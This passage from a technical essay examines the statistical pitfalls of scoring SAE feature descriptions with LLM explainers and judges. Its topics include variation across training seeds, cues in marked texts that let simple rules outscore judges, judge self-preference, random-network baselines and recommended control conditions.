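A team can remove this freedom by writing down the main metric, the judge prompt, the exclusion rules and the planned comparison before scoring. The paper can still include other analyses if the team reports all of them and labels them exploratory.

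Tuning a prompt is also a form of selection. If a team tries 20 equally good wordings on the same 50 features, the noise in the running example would make the best one look about 0.025 better than it is. Tuning by hand has a similar effect. After reading failed descriptions, a researcher might tell the explainer to mention parts of words, because several of the 50 features happen to respond to them. That instruction could help on those features without helping on the rest of the SAE.

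Researchers should therefore tune designs on one set of features, take any worked examples in the prompt from that same set, and test on a different set. They should tune the baseline as much as the new design, or the test will partly measure the difference in tuning effort.

### One trained SAE or the method that trained it

Testing on new features shows that a result holds for the rest of the same SAE, but not that a training method produces better SAEs. Training starts from random weights, so a different random seed would have produced a different SAE. Scoring more features from one SAE measures that SAE more precisely, but doesn't show how much SAEs trained from other seeds would differ.

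If a team trains S SAEs with each of two methods and scores n features from each SAE, then

variance of the difference between methods = 2 × (T + v/n) / S

Here v is the variance of scores across features, and T is the variance of the SAEs' true mean scores across training runs. The table uses v = 0.0175 from the running example and an assumed standard deviation of 0.005 for the true means.

| SAEs per method | Features per SAE | Standard error |
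|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.0092 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.0071 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.0067 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.0041 |

Five SAEs per method, with 200 features each, give a more precise comparison than one SAE per method with unlimited features. With only one, the team also can't estimate T from the data, so it can't calculate the correct standard error.

Having very few training runs limits the conclusions a comparison can support. With three runs per method, the six runs can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so a two-sided permutation test can't give a p-value below 0.10. With four runs per method, the minimum is about 0.03.

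### How much a new seed changes an SAE

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30% of their features. TopK SAEs, which keep only the strongest activations, depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

The overlap also depends on the size of the SAE. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features had a match under a new seed when the SAE had 512 features, 87.0% when it had 4,096 and 54.5% when it had 32,768. The largest SAE also allowed twice as many active features at a time, so size may not explain the whole drop.

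*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* presents the most detailed measurements, which come from 96 SAEs for GPT-2 that differed only in their seed. On average, a feature from one SAE reappeared in another about 75% of the time. Most features reappeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none.

Stable features also had higher detection scores, with 4.5 times as many perfect scores as unstable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11.3% for stable ones. An SAE that happens to contain more unstable features could therefore have a lower mean score.

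Individual features can change between seeds while the mean score stays nearly the same, if every seed produces about the same share of unstable features. Estimating T therefore requires scoring several retrained SAEs.

### Four similar SAEs, three seeds each

Chanin did this with the four variants mentioned earlier. All four are Matryoshka SAEs, which learn a nested dictionary in which the first part of the feature list has to rebuild the activations by itself, as does each longer part. The variants differed only in how many nested sizes each training step used, from one to four. There were three seeds per variant, for a total of 12 SAEs. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on 300 million tokens. Chanin saved ten snapshots of each but left the first out of the variance calculation.

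Only seven of 34 metrics showed a difference between variants that he considered clearly distinguishable from chance. On these, the variants accounted for more than 20% of the variance, which happened in fewer than one in 1,000 simulations with pure noise. Three of the seven measure how accurately the SAE rebuilds activations, so they are nearly the same metric. Another is the share of features that ever fire. Two come from sae-probes, a test of how well one or five features can classify texts across 113 tasks. The last measures whether changing an SAE's features can alter one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, without altering others.

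This last metric probably doesn't belong on the list, because the simulation assumes that training seeds have no effect, and here seeds account for 26% of the variance and variants for 25%. The difference between variants has a p-value of about 0.10 when tested against the variation between seeds.

The automated interpretability score isn't among the seven. Its variants' share is 16%, below the 20% mark, but just significant when tested against the variation between seeds. That would be modest evidence if a team had planned to test only this score, but it would mean little if someone had picked the score out of 34 metrics, since one or two of them would reach 0.05 by chance.

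The rankings lead to a similar conclusion. One variant had the best automated interpretability score with two of the three seeds, and another did with the third. The average rank correlation between seeds was 0.67, and three random rankings of four variants would agree at least this well about 5% of the time.

On nine of the 34 metrics, a different variant came first with each seed. A researcher who trained each variant only once would have reported whichever variant won with that seed. If every ranking were random, three different winners would occur 37.5% of the time, or on about 13 metrics. The count of nine is within what chance would produce, as Chanin also notes, so it is not evidence of unusually bad metrics.

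Training SAEs of this size with extra seeds can be practical, since each of the 12 took about three hours to train on one H100 GPU. Evaluating all the snapshots took far more computing time than training did.

### Four very different SAEs

Chanin also trained four SAEs that differed much more. Two were Matryoshka SAEs and two were BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the strongest activations across a batch of tokens. One of each type averaged 50 active features per token, and the other averaged 100. He trained them on 1.5 billion tokens, with one seed each.

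The metrics' rankings of these SAEs were more alike. The average rank correlation between pairs of metrics was 0.44, compared with 0.08 for the similar Matryoshka variants. Both figures exclude metrics that varied more between snapshots than between SAEs.

Noise alone could explain much of the low agreement between metrics (0.08), so that figure isn't strong evidence that they measure unrelated things. Averaged over all 34 metrics, the rank correlation between one seed and another on the same metric was only 0.24. A metric whose rankings change this much when the SAEs are retrained can't be expected to correlate strongly with other metrics.

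On the automated interpretability score, the standard deviation of the four SAEs' means was 1.8 times the variation between snapshots of one SAE. If both kinds of variation are normally distributed, comparing one snapshot of each would put two of these SAEs in the right order about 84% of the time. Chanin describes choosing a winner from one snapshot at this ratio as roughly a coin flip, which seems too pessimistic for a comparison of two SAEs. But with only one seed per design, the designs themselves may rank differently from these SAEs.

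### Effect sizes that change direction

Van der Ben and colleagues compared SAE types using only one trained SAE of each type per language model. The table shows the effect sizes (Cohen's d) on Pythia, some calculated from the published means and standard deviations. A positive value means the SAE named first scored higher.

| Pair | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
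| Matryoshka vs standard | −0.44 | 0.19 | 0.01 | −0.10 |
| BatchTopK vs standard | −0.28 | −0.01 | 0.10 | −0.18 |
| BatchTopK vs Matryoshka | 0.21 | −0.19 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

The standard SAE beats the Matryoshka SAE on simulation but loses to it on detection. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude from such reversals that a difference can't be reliably attributed to the type of SAE when the comparison uses one corpus and one draw. The conclusion is sound, but most of the reversals are too small to distinguish from noise. Each effect has a standard error of about 0.09, and only two of the 12 effects remain significant after Holm's correction. Both favor the standard SAE on simulation. Even these two results account only for the sampling of features, not for the choice of draw.

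On Apertus, van der Ben and colleagues describe all the effects as small, but their published means imply larger ones. Compared with the Matryoshka SAE, BatchTopK has an effect size of about −0.47 on simulation and 0.71 on detection. BatchTopK's detection lead, and so the apparent strong trade-off between the two metrics, may come from the unexplained change between experiments described earlier. Its simulation score also differed between experiments, from 0.508 in the comparison of SAE types to 0.672 in the explainer experiment, almost the same as the Matryoshka SAE's 0.675.

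The Apertus SAEs differed in size, training length and sparsity as well as type. The Matryoshka SAE had 51,200 features and 300,000 training steps, while BatchTopK had 65,536 features and 140,000 steps. The standard SAE had about 4,000 features active at a time, compared with 160 for BatchTopK. Retraining all three with new seeds would not separate the effects of these differences from the effect of type.

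### When metrics disagree

If a new design does better on detection but worse on simulation, noise is the first explanation to check. When a design has a true lead of 0.01 on two metrics, and the observed leads have independent errors with a standard error of 0.0094 each, the observed leads will have opposite signs about a quarter of the time. The evaluator should look at the confidence interval for each metric and repeat the comparison on new features, or on retrained SAEs if the claim is about a training method. Counting how many metrics favor each design is a poor substitute, since several of them may measure nearly the same thing.

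If both differences persist, the design may involve a trade-off, such as the one between narrow descriptions from the strongest examples and broader ones from random examples. A researcher who wants to know when a feature is active at all needs the broader description, while someone studying only its strongest activations may prefer the narrow one. Averaging the two results into one score would hide this trade-off.

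Metrics can also disagree because they measure different properties. If a prompt improves fuzzing scores but not detection scores, the team can claim that the descriptions identify tokens better, but not that they are better in general.

The best of Chanin's Matryoshka variants depended on the metric, and this held across retraining. With all three seeds, the variant with one nested size reconstructed activations most accurately, but the variant with two sizes came first on the sae-probes test with five features. Using more nested sizes may make individual features more useful for classification but reconstruction somewhat less accurate. Which variant is better depends on what the SAE is for, and a team that names its main metric before the comparison has already decided which of these matters more.

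## Differences that repeat but do not come from better explanations

Retraining SAEs, adding features and running more seeds all reduce random error, but they leave systematic error as large as before. A systematic error pushes the score in the same direction in every repetition. When an evaluator compares two designs,

observed gap = true gap + difference in systematic error + random error

Suppose the two prompts in the running example produce equally good descriptions, but the new one scores 0.01 higher because its phrasing suits the judge. With 200 shared features, a test at the 5% level finds a significant difference in about 19% of evaluations. With 1,000 features it does so in 67%, and with 5,000 in almost all of them. The gap would then have a tiny p-value and repeat on new features, even though the new prompt's descriptions are no better.

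Errors shared by both designs cancel, so the evaluator has to check whether a flaw in the metric affects the two designs differently. The evaluator can't tell this from repeatable scores. Chanin points out that an arbitrary function of the features could pass repeatability tests while measuring the wrong thing. He checked other SAEBench metrics on synthetic data with known features, but automated interpretability needs real text, so he couldn't check it this way.

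### Scoring well without the description

Some test items give away the answer. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing results on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features with their descriptions and scores. The sample covers 500 random features of GPT-2 small and 1,001 runs, and two judges produced all but one of the runs. Each run has 20 activating texts and five inactive ones. Chen compared the judges with two simple rules that use neither the description nor the words of the text.

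| Method of answering | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Yes if the centre token has a mark | 0.979 |
| Yes if the number of marks differs from the number in inactive texts | 0.969 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the description | 0.864 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with the description | 0.812 |

The judges' overall average is 0.838. The rules work because of how the pipeline crops and marks the texts. It cuts each activating text to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which puts the peak on the centre token in 91.3% of these texts. It then marks every token with at least 30% of the text's maximum activation, and the marked tokens nearly always include the centre. Inactive texts have no activations to guide the marks, so the pipeline picks positions at random. But it resets the random seed each time, so the same positions keep coming up, and they almost never include the centre. The pipeline also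 marks more tokens in inactive texts, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 in activating texts.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version had produced the runs. A wrong guess would change only the positions of the marks in inactive texts. If those positions were random, with 3.6 marks on 17 tokens, one would fall on the centre about 21% of the time. The centre rule would then score 0.880 and beat the judge on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is no clear advantage. The counting rule's score of 0.969 is more reliable because the rule ignores positions.

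Cues vary between pipelines. In the current version of delphi, the open-source pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, every inactive text has a mark at one fixed position, but only 4.3% of activating texts have a mark there. Answering yes whenever that position is unmarked scores ½ (0.957 + 1) = 0.978. The *SAEBench* test has no such cue because it shows the texts without marks.

In general, no rule that reads only the marks can exceed

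½ (1 + TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how differently the marks are distributed in the two classes. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Chen therefore proposes giving inactive texts marks from the same distribution as activating texts, which would hold every such rule to 0.5, but hasn't yet built such a test.

Chen also found that delphi shows the explainer 10 of the 50 test texts for each feature. An explainer that quotes its examples could benefit from this overlap. In a test with 50 activating texts, a gain of 10 percentage points on the ten shared texts would raise balanced accuracy by 0.01 in every run.

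### A significant lead with an unexpected source

The data used for simulation scoring can also contain a cue to which texts are active. The data that OpenAI released in 2023 mix each neuron's most activating texts with random ones and list the five strongest first. Predicting 1 for every token in those five texts and 0 elsewhere gives a mean correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the texts, so it can't have used this cue. The result shows how much of the score can come from telling active texts from inactive ones, without locating the active tokens.

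This matters for a comparison that Chen made on the same data. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of generating text, received the same descriptions as GPT-4 and scored 0.197. It did better than GPT-4 on 256 of 400 neurons, with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁸, so the difference is almost certainly real. But roughly three quarters of Jev's lead came from predicting which texts would have higher activations overall, and the rest came from predicting activations within a text. Jev had no lead by rank correlation. The result is therefore weak evidence that Jev is better at finding the tokens that a description refers to.

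### Did the cue change any conclusions?

The judges seem to have made little use of the centre cue. For each of three judges, Chen found 16 items on which the centre rule gives the wrong answer, and the judges got 14 or 15 of them right. It is less clear whether they used the number of marks. Their accuracy was somewhat higher on features where the counting rule also did well, but those features may fire more sharply and be easier to describe.

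Chen also tested whether the cue changes the ranking of features. For 49 features, Jev's simulation scores averaged 0.478 on Neuronpedia's cropped texts and 0.331 on new texts in which the peak could fall anywhere. The two sets also differ in length and in their share of inactive texts, so the cue may not explain the whole drop. The features ranked similarly on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.73, and the planned test found no evidence of harm to the ranking. However, this test can miss moderate harm. On artificial scores that mixed the effect of cropping with the scores from the new texts, it detected harm only once the weight of cropping reached 0.6.

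The test closest to a comparison of explainers used 105 published descriptions of the same 49 features. For 36 of the features, the description that scored best on the cropped texts also scored best on the new ones. But the best description differed between two halves of the same set of texts nearly as often as it differed between the two sets, so there were too few texts to tell whether the cue mattered.

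When two explainers describe the same features and the judge sees the same marked texts, a cue in the marks is more likely to hide a difference than to create one. If the judge answered 30% of the items from the cue alone, those answers would be the same for both explainers, and a true gap of 0.030 would shrink to 0.021. One explainer could still falsely appear better if its style helps the judge use the cue. For example, "fires on a single token" would help the judge reject texts with four marks, whatever else the description contained.

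### Random networks

A description can be accurate without revealing anything the language model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They sampled 100 features per SAE and used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as both explainer and judge.

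On the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers. The gap was wider on small models. In a control, the trained model received a new random vector for every token each time it appeared, so no word had a consistent representation. Scores then fell close to chance.

A likely reason for the overlap is that even a random network turns the same word into similar activations each time. An SAE can therefore contain a feature for "bank", and "the word bank" is a correct description of it. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to fire on one or a few different tokens, while features from trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. They claim only that an average interpretability score is not enough to show that SAEs capture more from trained models, not that SAEs capture nothing more. With 100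 features per SAE, the comparison could also have missed small differences between trained and random models.

Despite this result, comparing two explainers on fixed features is still valid, because both describe the same network. But if most of the features respond to single words, the evaluation mainly tests how well an explainer names words, and its ranking may not hold for more abstract features. Reporting the gap between explainers separately for single-word features and the rest would show whether it does. The problem is more serious when comparing SAEs, since an SAE with more single-word features could score higher without representing the model better.

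Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the SAE instead of the language model. They fixed the encoder or the decoder at random values, or let the decoder move only slightly from them, and trained the rest as usual. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues call this a match, but each score comes from a single run, so the 0.03 difference could be real. Chanin's untrained SAE did much worse than a trained one, so the metric can distinguish a trained SAE from a completely untrained one.

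### What the score leaves out

The interpretability score depends only on when features fire, so Chanin's SAE with a shuffled decoder scored as well as the original. After the shuffle, though, a feature that fires on words about retreating might add the direction that belongs to a feature about food. On RAVEL, the SAEBench test that involves editing one fact about an entity, the score fell from 0.697 for the original SAE to 0.290 for the shuffled one, about the same as for the random SAE.

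When two explainers describe the same fixed features, a score based on when features fire is a valid test of which explainer better describes that, but it isn't evidence about which better describes what the features do. A team that wants to use descriptions for steering needs a metric such as Liu and colleagues' output score. A score based on when features fire also can't distinguish two SAEs that differ only in their decoders, however many features the team adds.

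### Judges from the explainer's own family

Heap and colleagues used the same model as explainer and judge. A judge may favour descriptions in its own style, though there seems to be no direct evidence on whether this happens with feature descriptions. Research on this bias has mostly used chatbot answers and other general tasks, with mixed results.

*Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than expected. Two older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than expected. GPT and Claude judges also tended to favour other models in their families. Many of these effects were small, but they could still change rankings when all the models scored highly.

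An LLM judge may prefer its own answers because they are better, which would not be a bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known answers and found that much of the preference was justified. The unjustified part persisted mainly on tasks the judge itself did badly. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributes an average of 89.6% of the self-preference measured in four earlier studies to the judge's uncertainty on difficult questions. However, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that some self-preference remained after matching answers by length or by how predictable they were to the judge.

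This bias can affect detection scores less than it can affect quality ratings. In detection, the judge predicts which texts activate the feature, and its predictions are checked against the recorded activations, so liking a description does not raise the score. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) recommends comparing the judge's scores with reference judgments to separate bias from quality, and in detection the recorded activations already provide a reference. A judge might still understand phrasing from its own model family better, which would raise the score without making the description clearer to other readers. Metrics on which the judge rates descriptions directly, such as Liu and colleagues' functional score, are more vulnerable to this bias.

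An evaluator can measure this effect by having two judges score descriptions from two explainers, with one explainer and one judge from each family. Here is an invented example:

| Explainer | Judge from family A | Judge from family B |
|---|---|---|
| Family A | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Family B | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Explainer A scores 0.03 higher than explainer B with a judge from A's model family, and 0.01 lower with a judge from B's. If each judge favors its own family's explainer by the same amount h, and the true gap is g, then g + h = 0.03 and g − h = −0.01, so g = 0.01 and h = 0.02. If the judges favor their own families by different amounts, these two scores can't separate the true gap from the bias, and a third judge from an unrelated family would be a useful check.

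### Explainers tuned to the metric

Some teams train explainers to score well. Heap and colleagues describe how Choi and colleagues (2024) generated several explanations per neuron and fine-tuned a small Llama model on the highest-scoring ones. This training can make an explainer's descriptions more accurate, but it can also reinforce whatever else the metric rewards.

Detection scoring that uses random texts as inactive examples rewards broad descriptions. Suppose a feature fires only on "insulin", the description is "medical terms", and 1% of random texts are medical. A judge that follows the description exactly would label every activating text and 1% of the inactive ones as activating, for a balanced accuracy of 0.995. If half of the inactive texts were medical, the same description would score 0.75. Tuning an explainer on random texts therefore barely rewards more specific descriptions,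 and testing it on more random texts would not reveal that its descriptions are too broad.

A judge trained on such data can also learn to rely on cues in the texts instead of the descriptions. Chen trained a small model to predict activations on Neuronpedia's cropped texts, and it scored 0.526 on new features. The same model trained without descriptions scored 0.438, or 83% as much. On texts without the centre cue, the score of the model trained with descriptions fell to 0.193. A team that trains its own judge should therefore also train one without descriptions and report both scores.

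### Control conditions

Chen recommends reporting two controls on the same items as the main score. One is the best rule that uses no description, and the other is a shuffled explanation, where the judge receives the description of a different feature. A score counts as evidence about the description only if it beats the best rule and falls to that rule's level or below when the descriptions are shuffled. On the new texts, Jev's simulation score of 0.331 meets both conditions, since the best fixed-position rule scored 0.015 and shuffling lowered Jev's score to 0.013.

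The judges on Neuronpedia fail this standard, scoring 0.838 against 0.979. They may still have read the descriptions, since their mistakes rarely matched those of the centre rule, but their scores alone are not enough to establish that they did.

Each design needs its own shuffled control. Suppose that, given a wrong description, the judge marks 10% of the texts as active for design A and 25% for design B, regardless of whether they are active. With 4 active and 10 inactive texts, plain accuracy would be 0.67 for A and 0.61 for B, although neither set of descriptions contains information about the features. The shuffled controls would reveal this gap of 0.06. Balanced accuracy would remove it, because both designs would score 0.5.

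Other artefacts need other controls:

| Possible artefact | Control | Expected result if the descriptions are better |
|---|---|---|
| The judge understands one style better | A judge from an unrelated family | The gap remains |
| Longer descriptions score higher | The same length limit for both designs | The gap remains |
| Broad descriptions pass too easily | Inactive texts on similar topics | The gap remains or grows |
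| The explainer quotes test texts | Separate texts for explaining and testing | The gap remains |
| The explainer only names words | A list of the most activating tokens as the description | Both designs beat the list |

The list of tokens is an especially informative baseline because a short program can produce it. If neither explainer beats it, the evaluation has not shown that a language model adds anything to the descriptions of these features. An SAE trained on a random network is a similar baseline for comparing SAEs.

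A noisier evaluation can also fail to detect a true difference, so the evaluator should estimate how much each control changes the measured difference, with a confidence interval.

### Metrics that need no written explanation

A team can compare SAEs without an explainer. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, argue that using written descriptions adds prompts and settings that affect the score, and that a feature may have a clear meaning that is hard to put into a short phrase.

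Their main alternative is intruder detection, the odd-one-out test that Jedryszek and Crook used on a protein model. Four of the five texts activate the feature at similar strengths, and guessing is right 20% of the time. People averaged 65% on 56 features from a small language model, and 78% on the strongest activations. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. A faster method compares the texts by their embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) instead of asking a judge. Its correlation with the human scores was 0.48, compared with 0.84 for the language model judge.

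Intruder detection uses no description, but the number of marked tokens can still reveal the intruder. Paulo and Belrose mark random tokens in the intruder and match the number of marks only to the average across the activating texts. If the four activating texts have 1, 1, 1 and 5 marks, the intruder gets 2, which none of the others has. Intruder detection therefore needs its own comparison rule that picks the intruder from the marks alone.

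Intruder detection and ordinary scores both miss a feature's sensitivity, which is how reliably it activates on texts similar to those known to activate it. To measure this, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, showed a language model 15 texts that activate a feature, asked for ten similar ones, and calculated the share of the new texts that activated it. Of 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. With ten independent texts, a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would score 0.5 or lower about 3% of the time, so chance may explain some of the 82, but hardly any of the 23. Poor imitations don't seem to explain the low scores. In a blind test, human raters called 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its activating texts, compared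 with 83% for real activating texts.

These metrics can't rank explainers, because they don't use descriptions, but they help locate the cause of a low score. If people or models can spot the intruder for a feature but its description does badly on detection, the explainer has probably missed a pattern. If a new SAE scores higher than an old one on detection but not on intruder detection, its features may suit the explainer better without being easier to understand. When a description fits the activating texts but also fits many texts on which the feature doesn't fire, the description may be too broad, or the feature may fire on only part of the concept. Tian and colleagues use sensitivity to distinguish these cases, checking whether the feature also fails to fire on close imitations of its own examples.
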